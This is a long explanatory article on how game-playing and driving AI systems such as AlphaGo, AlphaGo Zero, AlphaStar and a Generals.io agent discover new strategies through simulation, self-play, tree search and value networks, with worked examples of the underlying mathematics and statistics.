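# How neural networks discover new strategies in simulation: AlphaGo's move 37 and what followed

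## What it means to discover a strategy in simulation

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in Seoul. Its best-known move is move 37 of the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis says that stone decided it about a hundred moves later. The program had started its training on the games of strong human players, but they almost never play such a move, so imitating them does not explain it.

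The explanation is that, after learning from human games, AlphaGo played a very large number of simulated games against versions of itself. Other programs that learn by trial and error have since surprised experts in poker, the board game Diplomacy and elsewhere. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems whose solutions astonished the people working on them. Some of these solutions were real discoveries, while others were tricks that earned a high score but were otherwise useless. Go is a good example for introducing the terms needed to tell the two apart.

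### Why nobody can calculate the best move in Go

Go began in China more than 3,000 years ago, according to *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025). Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. The player who has enclosed more territory at the end wins.

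In principle a computer could play any game of this kind perfectly. It would list every possible continuation to the end, mark each one as a win or a loss, and work backwards on the assumption that each side always picks its best option. The paper in which DeepMind described AlphaGo, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, puts the number of sequences at roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves per turn and d is the number of turns. In chess b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives something like 10^123 sequences. In Go b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives about 10^360. A computer that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them. (The figure of 10^170, which often turns up in accounts of Go, counts positions. It is smaller because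 many different orders of play lead to the same board.)

Scale does not seem to be the only technical problem with Go, although Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes that it is (Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Chess is also far too large to search to the end, yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 by looking some moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached. In chess, even a crude score, such as a count of the remaining pieces, carries a lot of information. *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, explains that in Go every stone has the same worth, and the lead depends on which groups will survive and which will connect. Go programs before AlphaGo could not reliably determine whether they were winning. They needed a way to judge positions, and nobody knew how to write one down as a rule.

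### Learning noughts and crosses from results

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has only 255,168 possible games, so a computer can search them all without learning, but the game is small enough to show how learning works. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine that learned to play it, using 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position the machine might face and held coloured beads, one colour for each free square. To make a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and played the square whose bead rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each bead used to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one more. After a loss, the operator kept the beads.

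Suppose a box holds four green beads and four red ones, so the machine plays green half the time. If it plays green and wins, three green beads are added and the chance of green rises to 64%; if it loses, one green bead is removed and the chance falls to 43%. After about twenty games against Michie, who played the best available strategy, the machine was drawing consistently.

The beads in the boxes form a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one, with nothing in between. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. Michie never told the machine which of its moves had won a game. Every move in a won game gained beads, including poor ones, and the poor moves became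 less likely than good ones only because they appeared more often in lost games.

That takes many games, and Michie's tournament ran to more than two hundred, all played by hand. A *simulator* removes this labour. It is a program that applies the rules of a game, or a model of the world, so that a learner can try actions quickly and with little effort. A simulator for noughts and crosses needs only a few lines of code to keep track of the grid, reject moves to occupied squares and check for three in a row. The learner also needs an opponent. In *self-play* the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the system, so it improves as the learner does. According to Dean, AlphaGo's policy played more than a million games this way.

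One more quantity matters, and for Go it may matter most. The *value* of a position measures how good the prospects are from there, while the game is still going on. The simplest way to estimate it is to count: if X went on to win 800 of the 1,000 games that passed through a position, X's chance of winning from there is about 80%. Silver and colleagues define value as an expected result,

$$v^{p}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both players follow policy } p\,\right]$$

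where s is the position and z is the final result, +1 or −1. (An 80% chance of winning then corresponds to a value of 0.6.) The p in the formula is easy to overlook. Ideally a program would have the value under perfect play, but nobody has records of perfect Go, so AlphaGo's developers used the value under its own self-play policy.

Counting past results works for noughts and crosses, which has 5,478 legal positions. In Go, nearly every position after the opening is new to all players, so a table of past results would have no entry for it. AlphaGo therefore uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples. A well-trained network gives sensible answers for new positions that resemble earlier ones. AlphaGo's *policy network* gives each possible move a probability, and its *value network* estimates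 the chance of winning from a given position.

A value network stores *correlations*, meaning statistical links between features of a situation and its eventual outcome. In noughts and crosses, for example, four lines of three run through the centre square, three through a corner and two through the middle of an edge. When both players move at random, X wins more often after starting in the centre than on an edge, but this correlation disappears when both play perfectly, because every opening then leads to a draw. A correlation that a network learns in self-play therefore depends on how that system plays, and may not hold for other players.

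### Copying experts and learning from outcomes

AlphaGo's training began with an *imitation policy*, a policy network that learns only to predict what skilled humans would do. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen before, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, where the best earlier system had managed 44.4%. They then trained a second policy network by self-play. The two training rules look almost alike:

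$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma} \qquad\qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\; z_t$$

The left-hand rule adjusts the weights σ of the imitation policy to make the move a, which a human played in position s, more likely, whether the move was good or bad. The right-hand rule adjusts the weights ρ of the self-play policy. Here the network chose the move itself, and the factor z makes that move more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

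Imitation tends to stay within its examples because a move that nobody plays is missing from the record of human games, and training drives its probability towards zero whether it is brilliant or a blunder. An imitation policy can still beat many of the people it copies, since a prediction based on thousands of players leaves out much of their individual carelessness. But nothing in its training favours moves they don't play. Under the self-play rule, one chance success with an unusual move makes that move slightly more likely next time, even if no human has ever played it.

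The results fit this account. The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Both had the same structure and started from the same weights, so they differed only in the training after that point. Silver and colleagues also tested the self-play network, without lookahead, against Pachi, an open-source Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The network won 85% of the games. This result is usually compared with a figure of 11%, which Dean gives as the score of AlphaGo's own imitation policy against Pachi. In the original paper, however, that score belongs to the best earlier network that had learned only from human moves. The increase from 11% to 85% therefore combines the effect of self-play with the effect of a better network.

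Even the clean comparison shows only that the self-play network was stronger. A player can get stronger without discovering a new strategy, by playing the usual moves with fewer mistakes.

### Three tests for a new strategy

Lee Sedol thought that move 37 went further. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In a documentary about the match, one of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean largely agrees. In *Learning to Play*, the Leiden computer scientist Aske Plaat (2026) describes a similar puzzle from student days. Teachers had said that computers could never do anything new because they were deterministic, yet chess programs kept producing moves that nobody seemed to have programmed. This is less paradoxical than it appears, because the rules of Go already determine which moves are good, much as the axioms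 of arithmetic determine which theorems are true. Nobody had worked out the answers, and a simple program can work out some of them.

It is hard to decide whether "creative" is the right word for that, but easier to decide whether a strategy is new, provided that "new" is defined in a way one can check. Here, a strategy is new if it passes the three tests of rarity, advantage and transfer.

A strategy is rare if human experts would seldom choose it. An imitation policy can estimate the probability that they would, which for move 37 was about 1 in 10,000. The players had made only 36 moves by then, so at least 325 points were empty, and a random choice among them would have been about thirty times as likely to produce move 37. Taken at face value, the estimate means that experts actively avoid such a move. However, the network failed to predict the human's move 43% of the time, and a model's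 estimates for very rare events are usually its least reliable.

Advantage means that the strategy does better than what experts would have chosen. The proper comparison is between many games played from the same position with the new move and many played with the usual one. A single win is poor evidence. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, so winning any one of them does little to show that a particular move was better.

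Transfer means that the gain persists outside the training setting, whether against opponents who had no part in the training, for a board game, or in the physical world, for a robot or vehicle.

Three invented cases show that these properties can occur separately. In the first, a faulty Go program plays its first stone at the very corner of the board. Hardly any expert would do this, because a stone there encloses almost no territory, so the move is rare but has no advantage.

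Suppose 60% of professional Go players answer a common attack with one move and 40% with another. A program plays a million games from each reply and finds that players win 53% of the time with the less popular reply and 50% with the more popular one. Suppose also that this advantage holds up in tournaments. The result is useful because it shows which of two known replies is better, but the program has not found a new strategy. The less popular reply has an advantage and transfers, but it is not rare, since 40% of professionals already played it.

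The last case is a racing simulator that doesn't model tyre wear. A program trained in it learns to slide sideways through every bend. No professional drives like that, but in the simulator its lap times beat everyone's. The strategy is rare and has an advantage in the simulator, but it has none on a real track, where the tyres wear out after a few laps.

Go avoids that failure because the program uses the same rules as the real game, but self-play can still go wrong in a subtler way. If every copy of a program answers a certain trap in the same wrong way, self-play will reward setting the trap, and the value network will learn a strong correlation between setting it and winning. The program will then lose to the first outside opponent who answers the trap correctly.

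## How simulators and self-play produce new behaviour

AlphaGo's self-play started from a network that already imitated human players, so it is hard to say how much of its later play came from them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned without human games. It began with random weights and therefore with random moves. Its developers supplied the rules, a way to score a finished game, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its merits.

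AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, while the earlier program had two. Given a position s, the network outputs a list p with a probability for every move, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that looks ahead by trying many lines of play and spends more tries on those that score well. Each try, or simulation, follows one line until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. After 1,600 simulations the program picks its move according to how many of them began with each candidate.
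2. For every position s in the game, the program stores two more things: π, the share of simulations that went to each move, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

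The 55% threshold in the last step reduces the chance that the new network passes by luck. If the two networks were equally strong, the new one would pass about one time in 50.

The adjustments in step 3 change the network's weights θ so as to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}\cdot\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the player won, the error is 0.64 for a network output of v = 0.2 and 0.01 for v = 0.9. The middle term, −π·log p, is the cross-entropy. It measures how badly the network's probabilities match those from the search, and is smallest when the two are equal. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by c = 0.0001. This penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

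Most of the new behaviour comes from the middle term, the cross-entropy. Suppose a position has only three sensible moves, and the network gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. The search then spends 400 of its 1,600 simulations on the first move, 80 on the second and 1,120 on the third, so π is 25%, 5% and 70%. The cross-entropy is about 2.28. Its minimum for this π is about 0.75, which the network can reach only by matching π, and that means raising the third move from 5% to 70%.

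### Why search makes the network stronger

The loop works only if π is usually better than p. It should be, because the network produces p in a single pass, without looking ahead, while the search examines what follows each move. Suppose the network gives a high probability to capturing a stone, because similar captures usually worked, but this capture allows a strong reply. Simulations that start with the capture will soon include that reply. The network rates the resulting positions poorly, so the search directs later simulations to other moves. The search has corrected the network using only the rules and the network's own evaluations of positions a few moves ahead.

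That correction would be lost without training, because the search covers only one position in one game and the program discards its results when the game moves on. Training changes the network's weights, which remain after the game and affect the network's output in every similar position. The next search of such a position then starts from better probabilities, so it wastes fewer simulations on the bad capture and can look deeper into the alternatives.

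Silver and colleagues measured how much of the search's playing strength ends up in the network. They used the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, was rated 3,055. This is much weaker, but still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

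A round is not guaranteed to improve the program. If the network badly overrates some type of position, the search will steer towards it, and training will then make the error more frequent. The results of the games eventually correct such errors, provided the program can exploit them when playing against itself.

The 2016 AlphaGo learned from self-play more crudely than AlphaGo Zero. Its policy-gradient rule, like Michie's matchboxes, rewarded every move of a won game equally, including blunders, so the errors averaged out only over many games. Silver and colleagues report in their 2016 paper that it played 10,000 batches of 128 games in one day. AlphaGo Zero was trained with a separate target for each position, based on a comparison of the available moves, so an excellent move could gain probability even if the player later lost.

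Policy gradient had another drawback for finding new moves. Although the self-play network was the stronger player on its own, AlphaGo performed better with the imitation network guiding its search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A varied set gives the search more alternatives to test.

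### Where untried moves come from

This concentration could have stopped AlphaGo Zero from discovering new strategies. The search allocates simulations according to each move's *prior probability*, which the network assigns before any simulation has tested the move. A move with a very low prior may get no simulations. Then π is zero for that move, and training lowers its probability further. The search could therefore permanently stop trying a good move that the network rated poorly in the first hours of training.

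One of AlphaGo Zero's two sources of randomness in training games is how it chooses early moves. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks a move at random in proportion to the number of simulations each move received, so a move that received 16 of the 1,600 simulations has a 1% chance of being played. Games therefore branch early into many different openings. After move 30, the program always plays the move with the most simulations.

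The other source acts before the search begins. The program mixes random noise into the prior probabilities of the moves available in the current position:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a, \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Dir}(0.03)$$

Dir(0.03) is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The small parameter, 0.03, makes the lists very uneven. On an empty board, which has 361 points, a typical draw adds at least two percentage points to the priors of about three moves and almost nothing to most of the others. Noise spread evenly would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to each move, which would rarely be enough to get one examined. Any given move gets the larger boost in a little under 1% of positions, but a three-day training run contains about a billion positions.

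The noise affects only which moves the search examines. If a move is bad, the simulations show it, the search turns to other moves, and the program usually plays something else. If the move is good, the search runs more simulations of it, π rises above p, and training makes the move more likely in similar positions, where the search will now examine it without the noise. Within a few rounds of training, the program can come to play the move regularly.

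Noise of this sort is much better at finding a good move than a good plan. DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, taking thousands of actions per game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might be better, but a policy that builds a few and handles them clumsily will lose more often than before. The first steps towards the better strategy therefore reduce the reward, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence at once.

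AlphaStar's developers solved this with human games. They first trained each policy to imitate human players, then rewarded some policies for following building plans taken from human games and penalised policies for straying too far from the imitation policy's probabilities. They found the human data critical for good performance. However, this training favours strategies that resemble those people already use. AlphaGo Zero's success without human data may therefore not generalise to other games, since a Go player can try one odd move and then carry on normally.

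### Five million games in three days

Over about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 19 games a second. It took about 0.4 seconds over each move. At 200 moves a game, each game would last 80 seconds, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. A professional who played five games every day for fifty years would finish about 91,000 games, which AlphaGo Zero played in 80 minutes.

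People become professionals after playing a tiny fraction as many games as AlphaGo Zero did, so the program learned far less from each game. Its advantage was the number of games it could play. A line of play that comes up once in 50,000 games would come up about twice in our imaginary professional's career, but about a hundred times in the program's three days of self-play.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the same time limits as the match in Seoul. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days. It played 29 million games, or about eight a second, a lower rate than in the first run because the larger network is slower. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

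AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win was overwhelming, but it came against an earlier version of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that ratings computed only from games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high, so they added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human strength. The games against Master are better evidence that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than any human, because Master had a record against human players.

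### Rediscovering the corners, and then leaving them

The paper's best evidence that the program found anything new comes from *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that experts regard as fair to both players. Professionals have studied these sequences for centuries, so they are a good record of what people already knew.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. At ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and balancing territory against influence. During training it discovered five joseki (standard corner sequences) that are common among professionals. At 47 hours, it most often played another common professional sequence, the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the third line from each edge. It later switched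 to a previously unknown variation. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe "unconventional strategies and creative new moves" that went beyond those in the matches against Lee Sedol and the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

These sequences pass the test of rarity, since no human record contained them. The evidence that they give an advantage is weaker, because the paper reports how often each sequence was played but gives no win rates. A program's favourite sequence can be poor, as the one at ten hours was. A later favourite is more credible because the program was far stronger by then.

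Much of AlphaGo Zero's play was not new. Its network chose the professional's move 49% of the time, only slightly less often than a network of the same design trained to imitate human players, which did so 54% of the time. The self-play program beat the imitator within its first day of training, which led Silver and colleagues to suggest that its strategy may be qualitatively different from human play. After the 40-day run, the stronger program agreed with professionals slightly more often, 51% of the time, so whatever made it superhuman must lie in the other half of its moves, or in a small part of them.

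AlphaGo Zero also learned tactics in a different order from people. One of the first tactics beginners learn is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, probably because the result depends on whether a stone stands in the way at the far side of the board, dozens of moves ahead. A person can see the repeating pattern and follow the diagonal, while the search has to play the moves out. AlphaGo's developers had avoided this problem in the 2016 version by computing the outcome of each ladder and feeding it to the network.

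### How self-play can go round in circles

Go players can mostly be ranked by strength, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will probably beat C. Self-play relies on this. When it fails, beating the previous version no longer means getting better. Inverse, a technology news site, quotes DeepMind's example of rock-paper-scissors, in which a program can keep beating its previous version without ever improving. A version that favours rock is followed by one that has learned to play paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again.

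The usual remedy is to train the learner against its earlier versions as well as its current one. In *fictitious self-play*, each new version trains against an even mixture of all earlier ones. Suppose the first version played rock and the second played paper. Plain self-play would next choose scissors, which beats paper. Against the mixture, scissors wins once and loses once, while paper wins once and draws once, so paper is the best choice. Each new version changes the mixture less than the one before, and over time the mixture approaches one third of each move, which is the game's equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

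AlphaGo's developers used a simple form of this in 2016. The learning network played each batch of games against an earlier copy picked at random from a pool. The developers added a new copy every 500 batches, so the pool held about twenty by the end of training. AlphaGo Zero had no such pool and still improved smoothly. It trained on its latest 500,000 games, which covered about seven hours of play and so came from several versions of the program. This mix may have served a similar purpose.

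StarCraft has many more strategies that beat one another in circles, so AlphaStar needed a more elaborate arrangement, which its developers called the league. Playing all old versions equally often wastes games on those the learner always beats, so the league picks opponents with a weight such as (1 − x)², where x is the learner's chance of winning. If the learner beats three old opponents 95%, 50% and 20% of the time, these weights give them 0.3%, 28% and 72% of the games, respectively, instead of a third each.

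The *main agents*, the policies that DeepMind meant to use against people, played half of their training games this way, 35% against current main agents, and 15% against *exploiters* and past opponents they had forgotten how to beat. Exploiters train only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to become good all-round players. A strange attack that works only against the current main agent is of little use in a tournament, but it forces the main agent to learn a defence. Exploiters also tried new combinations of troops more quickly than the main agents did, which added variety to the league.

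Training took 44 days and created almost 900 different players. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that players trained by plain self-play still earned a high rating, but they forgot more than players trained by the other methods, with a worse minimum win rate against their own earlier versions. A rating averages over opponents, so it can stay high even when a player can no longer beat one old strategy.

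### Faster simulators

All these methods need very many games, so what they can discover depends on how fast the simulator runs. This is unusually easy to see in work on Generals.io, an online strategy game, because the same researcher built a slow system and then a fast one. In the game, players expand across a grid, see only the area next to their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general.

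*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how Matej Straka trained an agent to play Generals.io. The first simulator ran at about 3,500 steps a second. A policy that moved at random almost never captured the enemy general, so it hardly ever received a reward to learn from. Straka therefore started from 16,320 human games. Self-play then settled into an all-out attack, which worked well enough to crowd out slower plans. To escape this, Straka added a pool of three past opponents and rewards for holding more land, armies and castles than the opponent.

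For the second system, Straka rewrote the simulator to run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. The new simulator ran about 50 million steps a second, about 10,000 times faster than before. The new policy trained for 260 billion steps without human games, extra rewards or past opponents, and then led the game's public ranking. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero's first training run contained about a billion moves, though the system ran 1,600 simulations to choose each one.

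*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives a more formal breakdown of the speedup. On the same ordinary processor, the new simulator ran 684,000 steps a second, 78 times as fast as the old one's 8,800. Moving it to one GPU multiplied its speed by about 63 again, for a total speedup of roughly 4,900 times. (The larger figure of 10,000 uses a slower measurement of the old simulator.) These tests used random moves. In training, a neural network has to choose every move and then learn from it. The main run took seven days to complete 260 billion steps, or about 430,000 a second on four GPUs, which is around 1% of the simulator's speed when it runs alone on one GPU. The simulator limited the first system's speed, but the network now takes up nearly all the time.

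Even the fast system could not learn from full-size games at the start, because random play rarely ended in a capture. Training began with the two generals two to six cells apart and moved them further apart in five stages. In a controlled comparison on one GPU, Straka and colleagues also found that policies trained with the extra rewards led those trained without them by about 150 Elo points after a day and 90 after two. The final system did not use these rewards, but a researcher with less computing power might still want them.

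The version that played against people still drew on the system's past, using weights averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. The averaged weights beat the latest weights in direct games, by 32 Elo points near the end of training. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging preserves answers to opponents that the current version no longer meets. If they are right, it provides some of the benefit of an opponent pool with almost no extra computation.

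Driving simulators have also become faster, but the faster ones leave out visual detail. A photorealistic simulator draws what a car's cameras would see, and it runs at only tens of frames a second. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) instead represents traffic as a list of positions, speeds and lanes. Its simulator handles 1.3 million agent-steps a second on one GPU and 2.8 million on eight, where an agent-step is one road user advancing by one time step. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system for driving, had a reported speed of 530,000 on eight GPUs.

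TerraZero's policies learn without any human driving data. The simulator takes real street maps and fills them with parked cars, building sites, jaywalkers and other drivers controlled by the policy itself, and it varies the size and handling of vehicles between runs. This lets the policy practise dangerous situations that recordings of ordinary traffic rarely contain. According to Wu and colleagues, the policy also drove on the left in cities where that is the rule, without being taught to. The simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane, so following the lanes on a new map is enough to put the policy on the correct side.

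*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), from a team that hopes to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu in Estonia, cites Gigaflow's record of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Self-play policies also drove the other cars in that test, so the record shows that Gigaflow's policy works well in the traffic it was trained for, but it is little evidence of how the policy would perform among human drivers.

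### When nobody can write the simulator

AlphaGo Zero needs the rules of Go to play its training games and to work out, during every search, what the board will look like after each move. In many problems, such rules are unavailable for one or both of these uses. AlphaStar could train in the real StarCraft game, but its developers avoided search because a player sees only part of the map and cannot work out exactly what will happen next.

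A program that isn't given the rules of a game can learn a model to search with. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaGo Zero in 2019, trains a network to predict how actions will affect later rewards, and searches through those predictions instead of positions computed from the rules. It still trains by playing the real game, so the learned model replaces the simulator only during the search.

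Replacing the simulator is harder for the training itself, as traffic shows. The laws of motion for a car are well known, but nobody can write down how a driver will react when another car cuts in. Several research groups have trained networks on recorded traffic to simulate those reactions. Wu and colleagues point out that such models are only as good as the recordings, and one widely used collection has very few cyclists. Most of the models also react little to what the learning car does, or become less realistic the longer the simulation runs.

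Traffic models learned from recordings are a particular problem for finding new strategies. An unusual manoeuvre creates situations that the recordings don't contain, so the model has to extrapolate how other drivers would respond. TerraZero instead trains with copies of its own policy and simple scripted road users. These react when a car tries something no person has tried, but they may not react as people would.

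## How a value network finds links that people missed

The 2016 AlphaGo used its value network to apply the results of many simulated games to positions that were not in those games. The network's input is the board, represented as 49 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. Some grids mark each player's stones, others mark simple facts such as how many empty points adjoin a group, and one gives the colour of the player to move. The first layer combines only points that are close together. Later layers combine those results over wider areas, and the last layer produces a single number between −1 and +1.

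For each training position s, with final result z, Silver and colleagues adjusted the network's weights θ by the rule

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,\bigl(z - v_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

Suppose the network's output v for a position is 0.2. If the player wins, z is 1, the difference z − v is 0.8, and training raises the output. If the player loses, z is −1, the difference is −1.2, and training lowers the output. Over many positions, these updates reduce the average squared error, (z − v)².

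A value network can learn to estimate the chance of winning from games recorded only as wins or losses, because predicting the true frequency of wins gives the lowest average squared error. If a type of position leads to a win 60% of the time, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a prediction of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and a prediction of 1 has an error of 0.40. The best prediction has an error only slightly lower than that of a 50% guess, so a network can make useful predictions and still have an error that looks poor.

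### When the network memorised its games

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete games between people. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions from games it had not seen. The network had *overfitted*, memorising how particular games ended and learning little that applied to others.

The data set had 29.4 million positions, but they came from only 160,000 games, or about 184 positions per game. Consecutive positions differ by one stone, and every position in a game has the same final result, so the network had only 160,000 separate results to learn from. If Black has an unusual cluster of stones in one corner by move 40 and goes on to win, that cluster may appear in well over a hundred training positions, all marked as wins for Black. The network can lower its error on all of them by treating the cluster as a sign of victory, even if the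 cluster did not affect the result.

The imitation policy learned from the same games without this problem. It predicted 60% of the moves in its training positions and 57% in new ones. It predicts the next move, which changes from position to position, so recognising the game helps much less.

To fix the value network, Silver and colleagues generated more than 30 million new games and kept one position from each. For each game, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The imitation policy played the first U − 1 moves for both sides, which gave a varied set of positions. The program then played one legal move completely at random, and the self-play policy finished the game for both sides. The program saved the position just after the random move, along with the final result. This took more than twenty times as many games as training the self-play policy.

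On the new data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test set. The gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, even though the network went through the 30 million positions about fifty times in a week of training. Memorising a game now improved the prediction for only one position instead of 184.

The size of these errors is harder to interpret than the gap, because the 2016 paper does not state their scale. Silver and colleagues later listed the 0.19 and 0.37 beside errors from AlphaGo Zero that they had measured with a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the older figures use that scale too, a program that always answers 50% would score 0.25, so the first network did worse than that on new games and the second did slightly better. The second network's error of 0.234 would correspond to well-calibrated predictions that typically lie about 13 percentage points from even. Such predictions give only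 modest information about any one game, but these games were between fast policies that made many mistakes, so the results were still far from settled.

In a separate test on positions from games between human experts, the value network was nearly as accurate as playing each position to the end 100 times with the self-play policy and averaging the results. The network used 15,000 times less computation.

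Later work showed that using one position per game was not the only remedy. For AlphaGo Zero's comparison with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a single network to predict both the human move and the result, and gave errors about the result only a hundredth of the usual weight. On the human games where the problem had first appeared, the network's error in predicting the result was 0.177 in training and 0.185 on the test set, so the games had not been at fault.

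Researchers can also extract more information from each game. In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) rebuilt AlphaGo's method with 30 million self-play games of their own, but recorded the winning margin as well as the winner. Their network estimates Black's chance of winning for 41 different values of *komi*, the points that White receives for moving second. It also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. A program with this network won 67.6% of its games against one with an ordinary value network.

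For one position in their paper, the network gave Black a 60% chance of winning at a komi of 1.5 or 2.5, 51% at 3.5 or 4.5, 42% at 5.5 or 6.5, and 34% at 7.5 or 8.5. The chance drops only at every second step because all 361 points usually end up belonging to one player or the other. Since 361 is odd, the margin is then odd too, so hardly any game ends with a margin of exactly two or four. Go players already know this, but the network learned it from game results alone.

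### Why faint links take so many games

Most links between a position and its outcome are much weaker. Suppose that one reply to a common attack wins 51% of games and another wins 50%. Someone who plays n games with each reply and compares the two win rates will get a difference that varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

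A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a difference of 0.01 this requires

$$0.01 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2}{0.01^2} = 20{,}000$$

games with each reply. Even then, a real gap of one percentage point would pass only about half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. Large gaps are much easier to find: five points take 800 games per reply and ten points take 200.

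Suppose this attack occurs in one game in a hundred. A professional who plays 91,000 games in a career and uses both replies equally often would play about 455 games with each, enough to notice a difference in win rate of about seven percentage points. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games would include 24,500 with each reply, enough to notice a difference of one percentage point.

Professionals also study one another's games, but they would have to know in advance which pattern to tally. Tallying every pattern would produce false positives, since about 45 of every 1,000 patterns that make no difference would pass the test of two standard errors by luck.

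Small gains in win probability add up because a game of Go contains many decisions. A player who gains one percentage point on each of twenty moves will win about 70% of games against an otherwise equal opponent. Over centuries of study, players would probably have noticed a common move that loses ten percentage points, but they could easily have missed many one-point errors.

A value network combines evidence from games that differ in many details into the same estimate, instead of keeping a separate tally for each pattern. This lets it use patterns that nobody thought to count. For the same reason, 20,000 is only a rough guide to how much evidence the network needs. The published errors are averages over all kinds of positions, so they do not show how small a difference the network can detect for a particular pattern.

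### Correlation and cause in self-play

Human game records are often misleading, however many there are, because players choose their own moves. An opening that wins 54% of recorded games may be good, or stronger players may simply like it. In AlphaGo's self-play data, the same policy finishes the game for both sides, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result.

The program picks the move before each stored position at random from the legal moves, so neither the position nor either player's habits influence the choice, much as a coin toss decides which patients receive a drug in a medical trial. The program is in effect running an experiment inside the simulator, where it intervenes in a game and observes who wins. Over many games, the results give an unbiased estimate of how good the new position is when the self-play policy plays both sides from there.

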